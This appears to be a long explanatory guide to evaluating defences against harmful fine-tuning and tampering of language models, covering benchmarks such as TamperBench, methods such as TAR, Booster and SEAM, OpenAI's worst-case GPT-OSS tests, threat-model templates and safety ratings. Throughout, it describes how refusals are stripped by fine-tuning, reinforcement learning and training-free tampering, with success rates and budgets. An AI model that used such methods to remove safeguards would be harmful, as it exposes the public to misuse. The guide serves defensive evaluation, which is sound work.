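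Several of these methods come from work that assumed a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues therefore also ran a weak LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They found the most damaging weak attack on each undefended model, searched for defence settings that withstood it, and then searched again for weak and full attacks on the tuned defence.

Tuning made a large difference in one case. Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated step of harmful training has little effect, cut the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B it lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41, and a version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full LoRA attack, every configuration of both defences, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82.

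The 0.07 applies only partly to hosted fine-tuning. The weak attack is a fair imitation of a careless customer who leaves a few harmful examples in an ordinary file and trains briefly. At the benchmark's batch size of 16, 64 steps cover about 1,000 examples, of which about 20 are harmful. A hostile customer could submit many more harmful examples and could disguise them.

In other respects, the weak attacker is too powerful. It could search over the learning rate, schedule and LoRA rank, which many providers set themselves, and make 40 attempts without an account suspension. The test also had no data screen and no safety check before serving. A provider considering Booster for a hosted service should rerun the weak attack with that service's limits and checks, as in Step 4, but a developer releasing weights should judge Booster only by the full attack.

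### Extending the budget

A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Qi and colleagues give this as an example of a security claim with clear limits. The time limit makes sense for a safe because a guard or the police may arrive. Nobody interrupts a person training a downloaded model, so a tester has to find out how the protection changes as the attack continues.

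Continuing to fine-tune usually costs little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It also finds that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only around several hundred steps. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed in early drafts that TAR resisted thousands of steps, but reduced this to hundreds in the published abstract.

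In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues tested the effect of longer training. They borrowed a check from research on adversarial inputs, where researchers double the length of an attack to see whether it still becomes more successful. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four models and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run used LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. They measured harm and capability at 21 points during each run and attacked undefended copies of the models with the same recipe.

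All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with, and the StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended copy, so many of the defences did little to delay it.

The count of 72 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the smallest rise was only 0.022, each run used a single seed, and a defence could let harm rise slightly and still be worth having. The undefended copies give stronger evidence. After three epochs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one ended at 0.528, so the choice of defence, or having one at all, made almost no difference.

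Results on the other models varied more, as these runs at the highest learning rate show.

| Defence and model | Harm score | Capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.013 at release, 0.393 at the end | 45.1% → 53.7% |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B-β | 0.028 at release, 0.521 at the end | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | 0.363 at its peak, 0.241 at the end | 45.5% → 25.5% |
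| VAA, Zephyr-7B-β | Never above 0.069 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

The Vaccine run is the worst outcome for a defender, because the attacker ended with a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one they had downloaded. In the CTRAP run, the attack reduced capability by seven points but left a usable model, well short of the collapse that CTRAP is meant to cause. VAA on Qwen3-8B came closer to collapse, although VAA is meant to preserve refusals. That model ended at roughly the level of guessing, so its harm score overstates how useful it would be to anyone.

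VAA on Zephyr is the exception to the general failure. VAA trains a model to keep refusing under small changes to its weights, with extra emphasis on the safety examples it handles worst. It kept Zephyr's harm score low at all three learning rates. But the defended Zephyr started with a capability score of 42.5%, against 66.4% for the undefended model, so a developer would lose about 24 points before release. Some of the low harm score may reflect a weaker model. VAA did much worse on Llama-3.1, and nobody yet knows whether it would work on Zephyr against a longer or different attack.

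Zloczower and colleagues also kept the attack simple, using one dataset and one objective and not adapting it to any defence. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against those defences, but the exception may not hold up against a stronger attack. They also chose the settings for four of the defences using the same capability questions they later reported results on, so models with those defences may look slightly more capable than they are.

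The early measurements also don't show how well a short attack would work. The learning rate rose for the first 337 of 3,375 planned steps, so the model at step 100 is different from one produced by an attack designed to last 100 steps. A tester who wants to find the successful attack that needs the least compute has to run separate short attacks.

These harm scores aren't comparable with TamperBench's. Zloczower and colleagues used the small trained judge and different test prompts, so Llama-3.1's score of 0.528 doesn't mean it stayed safer than the models that scored over 0.8 in TamperBench.

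### Tampering that needs no training

Most defences for open weights are designed for attackers who fine-tune the model, but an attacker who only wants to bypass refusals may not need to train anything. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against two well-known kinds of tampering that involve no training.

Both defences largely failed. Across several models and three sets of harmful requests, attack success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. On one set of requests, the rate for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM, from 5% to 28% with TAR, and from 13% to 86% with no added defence. SEAM's trap doesn't work against this attacker because it only affects someone who follows the harmful gradient.

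The figures depend partly on how Kuo and colleagues counted successes. In the stronger of the two attacks, they tried up to 96 configurations and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With a single configuration chosen in advance, the attack worked on 58% of the same requests for SEAM but only 6% for TAR. SEAM therefore clearly fails, while an attacker facing TAR would often have to look through many responses to find a harmful one, which is tedious but possible on a private machine.

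Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both defences. Their TAR simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original, so the original might do better. They also showed that adding one kind of training-free tampering to the defence's training made it somewhat more resistant, so the gap may be partly fixable.

A tester should try more than one kind of training-free tampering. TamperBench's attack on internal representations was fairly mild on models of similar size, and a tester who stopped there might have concluded that training-free tampering was a minor threat. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists other changes that can weaken safety, such as pruning a model, merging it with another or storing its weights at lower precision. Researchers have not yet tested these systematically against methods built to resist tampering.

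### Measuring what remains when safeguards fail

Before OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, its researchers instead assumed that a determined attacker would remove the model's refusals, and tested how dangerous it would be without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which used GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of the two models.

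The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then used a web browser and specialist data to train one version to be as good as possible at biology, and trained another to be as good as possible at hacking contests.

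The biology training improved the model's test results, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it became more capable. The trained model beat other open-weight models on most tests, though usually not by much. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3, then one of the company's strongest closed models, on one test and lower on the other three. It scored about the same as o3 on a separate set of tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

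The hacking training made little difference. GPT-OSS already answered hacking requests, and its failures mostly came from ordinary problems, such as poor time management or stopping too soon. In simulated computer networks, no model in the comparison, including o3, completed any task without hints.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. Since the modified GPT-OSS was no more capable overall than o3, the results counted in favour of release.

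| | Test of whether a safeguard lasts | OpenAI's worst-case test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | The safeguard may hold | The safeguard will fail |
| What the attacker tries to gain | Answers the model would refuse to give | The greatest possible ability in a dangerous field |
| Main measure | Harm score, with a limit on lost capability | Performance on expert tasks |
| Comparison | An undefended copy after the same attack | Other available models and human experts |
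| What it can justify | A claim that tampering costs more | A judgement that the model adds little risk even after tampering |

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-OSS with other open models without giving those models the same malicious training. This was cautious, because it probably underestimated the other models and made GPT-OSS look relatively more dangerous. But the tests may also have understated what GPT-OSS could do, because the specialist datasets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried further pretraining on biology texts.

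A release can also add little risk compared with existing models and still be part of a dangerous trend. If each developer compares its model with the last one released, small increases could add up to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted in a single release. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk too. A developer using their method today would need to compare against current models, since o3 and the open models of mid-2025 have long been overtaken.

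Given how the defences in this step performed, a developer of a highly capable model should run the worst-case test whether or not it has added a defence. The test is less informative about everyday misuse such as scams, where a safeguard may prevent some harm by making misuse even slightly harder.

### What developers report

Very few developers publish either kind of test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one frontier open-weight release, GPT-OSS, whose developer reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. The paper's examples come mainly from 2025, so the count may miss newer models such as Inkling. The GPT-OSS tests also measured worst-case capability, not how much work it takes to remove the refusals.

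*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduces software for testing models with their safeguards removed, likewise found no public sign that leading developers thoroughly evaluate this risk. It notes that Meta generally didn't publish numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. Developers may run unpublished tests, but a hospital or regulator can't rely on those.

Outsiders can fill part of the gap because anyone can download the weights and run TamperBench on them. They can also check a developer's claims more thoroughly than they could for a closed model. But they usually get the weights on release day, too late for their results to change the decision to publish.

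## Step 7: state the threat model and read other people's claims

A developer could say that a method "preserves safety under fine-tuning" after testing it on one careless customer's file, or after months of attacks on released weights. Readers can't tell which unless the developer also states the threat model. This takes about half a page, and much of it can come from the control inventory in Step 1.

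### The eight items

The last column of this table gives a case in which the item changed the conclusion.

| Item | What to write | How it can reverse a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Hosted, open weights, or hosted with downloads | Gradient surgery did well on a simulated service, but anyone with the weights can leave it out |
| Kind of user | Careful, careless or hostile, and the harmful share of their data | Freezing layers saved most refusals at 5% harmful data and almost none at 35% |
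| What the user can see and change | Data, each training setting, losses, token probabilities, weights | An attack through Tinker failed with fewer than five training steps and succeeded with ten |
| Budget | Steps, batch size, examples, number of runs, money | Booster held up against a weak attack on Qwen3-8B and failed against a full one |
| What the provider enforces, and when | Each method or check, and whether it acts before, during or after training | BackdoorAlign does nothing unless the provider puts a secret string before each prompt |
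| What counts as failure | The measure, the judge, the threshold and the number of attempts | One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time by one judge's count and 2.7% by another's |
| Capability limit | The benchmark, the largest loss allowed, and what the defence itself cost | The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B had lost over two thirds of its MMLU-Pro score |
| What the tests left out | Attacks, settings and models that nobody tried | SEAM resisted several fine-tuning attacks but not tampering without training |

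The threat model statement should give the budget as both the number of steps and the batch size, because 500 steps cover 2,000 examples at a batch size of 4 and 32,000 at a batch size of 64. It should also give the full training recipe and the number of random seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports "surprising variance" in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

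The definition of failure matters most for self-destructing models. *TamperTest*, a 2026 framework for testing open-weight models, multiplies a safety score by a capability score at intervals during an attack. If a model's safety score stays at 0.9 while the attack cuts its capability from 0.6 to 0.1, the product falls from 0.54 to 0.09, which counts against the defence. TamperBench would discard the same run because the model had lost too much capability, which counts in the defence's favour. Either rule is reasonable, but a reader who doesn't know which one applies could misjudge a method like SEAM.

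One benchmark is probably enough for the capability limit. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering cut MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10%, scores on each of four other capability tests also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. Harm measures agree less well. Increases in the StrongREJECT score correlated at 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety benchmarks, so if only one extra test is possible, it's worth making it a second harm measure.

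### The statement filled in twice

The hosted example below describes a hypothetical service based on the layer-freezing results of Lee and colleagues from Step 2. The open-weight example uses the TamperBench results for the public TAR model.

| Item | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with layers 0–17 frozen, on a hosted service | TAR model, released with its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Hosted, with no weight downloads | Open weights |
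| Kind of user | Careless (5% harmful data) and hostile (15% or 35%) | Mainly hostile |
| What the user can see and change | The user supplies the data and can query the finished model | Everything |
| Budget | One job of 100 examples; the provider should add the steps and price | 40 runs for each of eight fine-tuning attacks, with up to 1,024 steps per run, and one attack without a search; probably a few thousand dollars at most |
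| What the provider enforces, and when | Frozen layers during training; no data screen and no test before serving | Hardening before release; nothing afterwards |
| What counts as failure | The model refuses fewer than 70% of harmful test prompts | The worst StrongREJECT score is no lower than the undefended model's worst |
| Capability limit | None yet; the provider should set one for the customer's task and for harmless prompts | The attacked model may lose up to 10% of its MMLU-Pro score; TAR scored 18% before any attack, against about 45% without the defence |
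| What the tests left out | Disguised data, several jobs in a row, settings that customers can change | Longer training, reinforcement learning, pruning, merging |

The 70% threshold is invented, and whether the method passes depends on it. The worst of the three runs at 5% harmful data ended with a refusal rate of 74%, so the method passes at 70% but would fail at 80%. A tester should choose the threshold before seeing the results.

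Someone could describe either method as one that "preserves safety under fine-tuning". A scoped claim for the hosted service would be:

When 5 of a customer's 100 fine-tuning examples are harmful, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refuses 74–92% of harmful test prompts if the provider freezes layers 0–17, compared with 0–10% without freezing. With 15 harmful examples, it refuses only 8–14% even with freezing, so freezing does not stop a hostile customer.

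For the released model, it would be:

Against an attacker who has the weights and tries 40 runs of each fine-tuning attack, TAR lowers the worst StrongREJECT score by 0.12, but the attacked model still scores above 0.74. TAR also cuts the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half before any attack.

These claims are less flattering than the vague one, but people can act on them. A host would learn that freezing works only if it first screens the fine-tuning data to keep the harmful share to a few per cent. A developer planning a release would learn that TAR removes little of the risk and has serious drawbacks, and that the developer still needs to know how dangerous the model is without refusals.

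### The immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which Rosati's team published shortly before RepNoise, sets out four conditions for a successful defence. Step 5 summarised them in a sentence, but readers need the exact definitions to judge a claim that a defence meets them.

**Resistance** comes in a strong and a weak form. Let $f(t)$ be the defended model's harm score after $t$ steps of harmful training, and let $\varphi$ be the highest score the defender will accept. Strong resistance means that $f(t) \le \varphi$ however long the training lasts. Weak resistance only delays the failure, which happens at step

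$$t^* = \min\{t : f(t) > \varphi\}.$$

The defender wants $t^*$ to be more steps than the attacker's budget allows. If $\varphi = 0.2$ and the harm score is 0.05 after 100 steps, 0.15 after 500 and 0.40 after 1,000, the model has weak resistance to at least 500 steps. A tester who stopped at 500 would have seen no failure and might have mistaken this for strong resistance. No experiment can show strong resistance, because every experiment stops after a finite number of steps. Showing it would require a mathematical guarantee, which the paper encourages researchers to look for.

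The paper suggests two ways to set $\varphi$. The strict way uses the harm score of the original safety-trained model before any attack. The lenient way only requires the defended model to end up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack, and the paper doesn't consider this a real defence. TAR's improvement of 0.12 meets the lenient standard but falls far short of the strict one.

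**Stability** compares the defended and undefended models on harmless tasks before any fine-tuning, so it sets no capability limit for an attacked model. A complete statement must also set one.

**Generalization** can be in-domain or cross-domain. In-domain generalization requires the defence to work only against new examples of the same kind of harm. Cross-domain generalization, which is much harder, requires it to work against a different kind of harm, for example when a model hardened with toxic text is attacked with harmful questions.

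**Trainability** means that the defended model can learn a harmless task in about as many steps as the undefended one. The paper makes this optional, since a model that nobody can train is still safe from harmful training. But it argues for including trainability because honest users who can't train the model will want to remove the defence. A good test uses tasks the model does badly before training, because otherwise there is little learning to measure.

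Rosati and colleagues later presented RepNoise as "a defence that fulfills all these conditions." Their own tests supported this claim for weak resistance and in-domain generalization. It was not true of the harder versions, since RepNoise could fail against a different set of harmful questions, and the repeat tests in Step 6 cast doubt on the weak resistance too. A developer who uses these conditions should say which version of each the model meets and for up to how many training steps.

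The conditions cover supervised fine-tuning but, as the paper acknowledges, not reinforcement learning or direct editing of the weights. The paper's threat model distinguishes an attacker who has the weights from one who uses a fine-tuning API, but the conditions are the same for both. They don't account for a provider's ability to screen data or refuse to serve a model.

### The survey's threat model

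The threat model section of the survey by Huang and colleagues takes nearly the opposite approach. It describes only a hosted service whose users control nothing but the data. A share $p$ of the user's dataset is harmful, and benign fine-tuning is the special case where $p = 0$.

Stating $p$ is a simple way to prevent one of the most common misreadings, because readers can't mistake "keeps its refusals at $p = 0$" for resistance to an attack. "Keeps its refusals for $p$ up to 0.05" is also clear if the dataset size is given with it, since 5% of 100 examples is 5 and 5% of 10,000 is 500.

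Huang and colleagues keep two of the four conditions, resistance and stability, as goals but redefine stability. In their survey, a defence is stable if a model fine-tuned with it does as well on the customer's task as one fine-tuned without it. This is closer to what the 2024 paper calls trainability. A reported "stability" score might therefore measure general knowledge before fine-tuning or film-review accuracy after it, and a defence can do well on one and badly on the other.

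The survey doesn't list generalization as a goal, but its rule about separate sets of harmful examples (Step 4) partly addresses it. The survey also doesn't specify a limit on the attacker's training steps, jobs or money. That omission doesn't matter if customers can submit only one file and can't change any settings, but few real services are that restrictive.

### Official guidance

The US standards agency, NIST, covers deliberate misuse in the second public draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST asks developers to write threat profiles before they train a model. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks needed to cause the harm, how the model helps with each task, and the harm itself. These profiles are broader than the template above, which ends with the harmful answer and doesn't cover whether that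 answer would help anyone.

The draft also usefully asks developers to compare a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a real attacker. If the red team has less, the developer can compensate by making the team's task easier, for example by giving it more access to the model. The developer should then allow for any remaining gap when interpreting the results. Few papers on fine-tuning defences do this, and it would have helped with TAR, whose simulated attacks were much shorter than a real one could be.

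For each red-team exercise, NIST recommends recording the goal and the team's composition, expertise, resources, access and time. A developer could record all of these without mentioning the learning rate, the number of runs or the capability of the attacked model. The guidance also excludes accidental harm, so it doesn't cover careless customers.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI works at a higher level. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety, summarises several of the code's measures. Companies that sign the code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They write scenarios for each risk, include open-ended testing in their evaluations, and set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk,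 with safety margins in case a safeguard fails.

None of the measures in that summary requires a developer to state a fine-tuning recipe or budget. The safety margin still has a clear use for weight releases, because a developer could run a worst-case test like OpenAI's in Step 6 and check whether the risk stays below the threshold.

The table compares the three more detailed proposals with the template.

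| Item | *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* | Huang and colleagues' survey | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Weights or fine-tuning API | Hosted only | Any level of access |
| Kind of user | Hostile; trainability covers honest users | Hostile and careless | Hostile |
| What the user can see and change | Everything, if they have the weights | Data only | Access and information, but no list of training settings |
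| Budget | Training steps; also advises varying the learning rate and number of examples | None | Expertise, resources and time |
| What the provider enforces, and when | Not in the conditions | Full control of training and deployment | Tests with and without safeguards |
| What counts as failure | Harm score above a set threshold | High harm score, with no threshold | The red team reaches a set goal |
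| Capability limit | For the defended model before an attack | For the customer's task after fine-tuning | None for an attacked model |
| What the tests left out | Asks for the conditions under which the defence breaks | Not an item | Asks for limitations and for any information the red team lacked |

The immunization paper is the best starting point for a weight release, and the survey is the best one for a hosted service. A company that offers both would have to combine them, and should then avoid the word "stability" or define it each time.

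### A checklist for readers

Most misleading claims about these methods accurately report a test, but readers, and sometimes the developers, apply the result to a situation the test did not cover. Readers can use these questions to spot the common cases.

| Mismatch | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| A hosted-only method presented as protection for open models | Would the method still run if the user owned the training script? |
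| A fixed attack budget presented as durability | Was the harm score still rising when the test stopped? |
| A harmless-data result presented as resistance to attack | What share of the training data was harmful? |
| A failure with open weights presented as proof that a method is useless to hosts | Can a provider enforce the limits within which the method worked? |
| An average over many attacks presented as the worst case | What did the single most damaging run achieve? |
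| A ruined model presented as a safe one | How well did the model do on harmless tasks and harmless prompts? |
| A familiar term used for a different attacker | Which parts of the model could the attacker train? |

The last mismatch is in how much of the model the attacker trains. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) studies an attacker who leaves the main part of a model unchanged and trains only a linear layer on its outputs. To keep the mathematics manageable, the theoretical analysis assumes that the main part is linear too. But anyone who downloads a language model can train all of it, and a reader who knew only the word "immunization" might expect the result to cover that.

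Its November 2026 successor, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, tests a method called BECON on language models in what it calls open-weight settings. The attacks use only harmful examples and vary the number of epochs and the learning rate, and an additional test trains every weight. The paper concludes that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it" and describes a clear trade-off between resistance and overall performance. This claim is well scoped, but to choose between BECON and another method, a developer would still need to know how many steps of delay it adds and how much that delay would cost an attacker.

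### Three abstracts

Abstracts have little room, so they needn't include all eight items, but they should include enough for someone who reads only the abstract to apply the result to the right setting.

In the abstract of their auditing-agent study, Egler and colleagues write that their auditor is "able" to detect hidden-code attacks that get past safety evaluations and content moderation. This implies hosted fine-tuning, since only a provider has both the customer's dataset and a reason to moderate it. They also acknowledge that "benign fine-tuning with unintentional subtle safety degradation remains a challenge", which is the weakness that matters most for careless customers. An auditor that is "able" to detect an attack may do so in some audits but not reliably, so a provider needs to know the detection rate and the false positive rate. Step 3 showed how much the false positive rate can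 matter when few jobs are attacks.

The abstract of **TamperBench** says that "current alignment-stage defenses largely fail to withstand attack sweeps". It gives the setting (open weights), the number of models (21) and the number of attacks (nine), which is more detail than most abstracts include. "Sweeps" means that the attacker tried many configurations. The claim is narrower than it may seem, because the paper focuses on defences that make a model refuse and leaves out those that keep harmful knowledge out of a model, such as filtering the pretraining data. A hosted provider could also misread the abstract as a reason to drop refusal defences, but Booster's result against the weak attack suggests that some may help when the provider limits the training.

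According to its abstract, *TamperTest* monitors a model "during the entire fine-tuning trajectory", unlike evaluations that measure it only before and after an attack. This is an improvement because harm can peak and then fall as an attack ruins the model. But the trajectory ends when the tester stops training, so the test still covers only a fixed training budget.

This affects its main measure, the tamper resistance integral, which is the area under the curve of safety multiplied by capability. Suppose capability stays at 1 throughout. Model A is fully safe for 500 steps and then fails completely, while Model B has a safety score of 0.5 for all 1,000 steps. Both have an area of 500 after 1,000 steps. If the tester had stopped after 500 steps, Model A would have scored 500 and Model B 250, so A would have looked twice as resistant. An attacker who can run 600 steps would prefer to attack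 Model A. Publishing the whole curve along with the integral would avoid the problem.

### One indicator for both settings

The same confusion between settings can affect company ratings. The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute has an indicator called "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning". The December 2025 edition lists what each of eight companies allows, distinguishing hosted fine-tuning from full weight releases. Expert reviewers grade this indicator only as part of "Current Harms", a group of seven indicators for which each company gets a single grade from A to F. The reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.

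Putting both settings on one sheet shows that OpenAI and Google each offer hosted fine-tuning of some models and release the weights of others, which separate lists would hide. The sheet also distinguishes a company's most capable models from its less capable ones, which matters because removing the refusals from a weak model does less harm.

The sheet's weakness is its assessment of hosted services. According to the sheet, the indicator matters because "supervised fine-tuning preserves core safety guardrails while enabling responsible customization". A threat model statement is meant to replace vague claims like this. In the 2023 study, fine-tuning through a hosted service removed most of a model's refusals, so the claim can hold only for filters that run on the provider's own servers.

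For Anthropic and Google, the sheet contains only the statement that "safety mitigations are in place" and a link to company documentation, with no detection rate, harm score or attack result. Yet the index describes the Current Harms group as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". The grading scale reserves an A for strong resilience to adversarial attacks, which a reviewer couldn't judge for fine-tuning from this evidence. If a company says nothing about fine-tuning or releasing weights, the index treats it as offering neither, which can only help the company.

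Weight releases get a harsher but equally untested assessment. Most of their entries include the remark "no tamper-resistant safeguards". This is probably accurate, but it could encourage a developer to add a method like TAR just to remove the remark, even though all five hardened models in TamperBench failed. GPT-OSS got the same entry in 2025 as any other release, although OpenAI had tested how dangerous the model could become without refusals. Readers can learn more about the risk from that test than from the presence of a hardening method.

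Releasing weights also counts against a company's grade for fine-tuning but in its favour for user privacy, because a neighbouring privacy indicator in the same group asks whether people can run the company's best model on their own machines. The hospital in Step 3 would face this trade-off, but readers can't tell from a single grade how a reviewer resolved it.

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* keeps the definition and adds Mistral. It drops the remark about missing safeguards from the entries for OpenAI's and Google's open models without explanation, but keeps it for the other six companies. A reader could easily conclude that GPT-OSS and Gemma had become harder to tamper with.

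Readers can't tell from the grades how much the indicator counts. Meta had released the weights of its leading model as of the 2025 edition but kept those of its new one private in 2026, which is an improvement on this indicator. Its Current Harms grade still fell from D+ to D−. Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases the weights of its best model, rose from D to C−. The index added two indicators and changed some of its reviewers between the two editions, so both grade changes may have other explanations.

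Mistral, which received an F, objected that the index penalises open models. In a statement reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it said that businesses using its models decide how to fine-tune them and can build in the controls they need. This fairly describes careful users, and Z.ai's grade suggests that releasing weights doesn't by itself lead to an F. But Mistral's argument doesn't address hostile users, who can choose to have no controls.

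The index could keep both settings on one page and ask for different evidence in each. For a hosted service, it could report how many hostile test jobs ended with the company serving a harmful model, and how many harmless jobs the company rejected. For a weight release, it could report the worst harm score within a stated budget and capability limit, and what the model can do in dangerous fields once its refusals are gone. Many companies would have nothing to enter at first, and the index could mark those results "not tested" instead of assuming the safeguards work.
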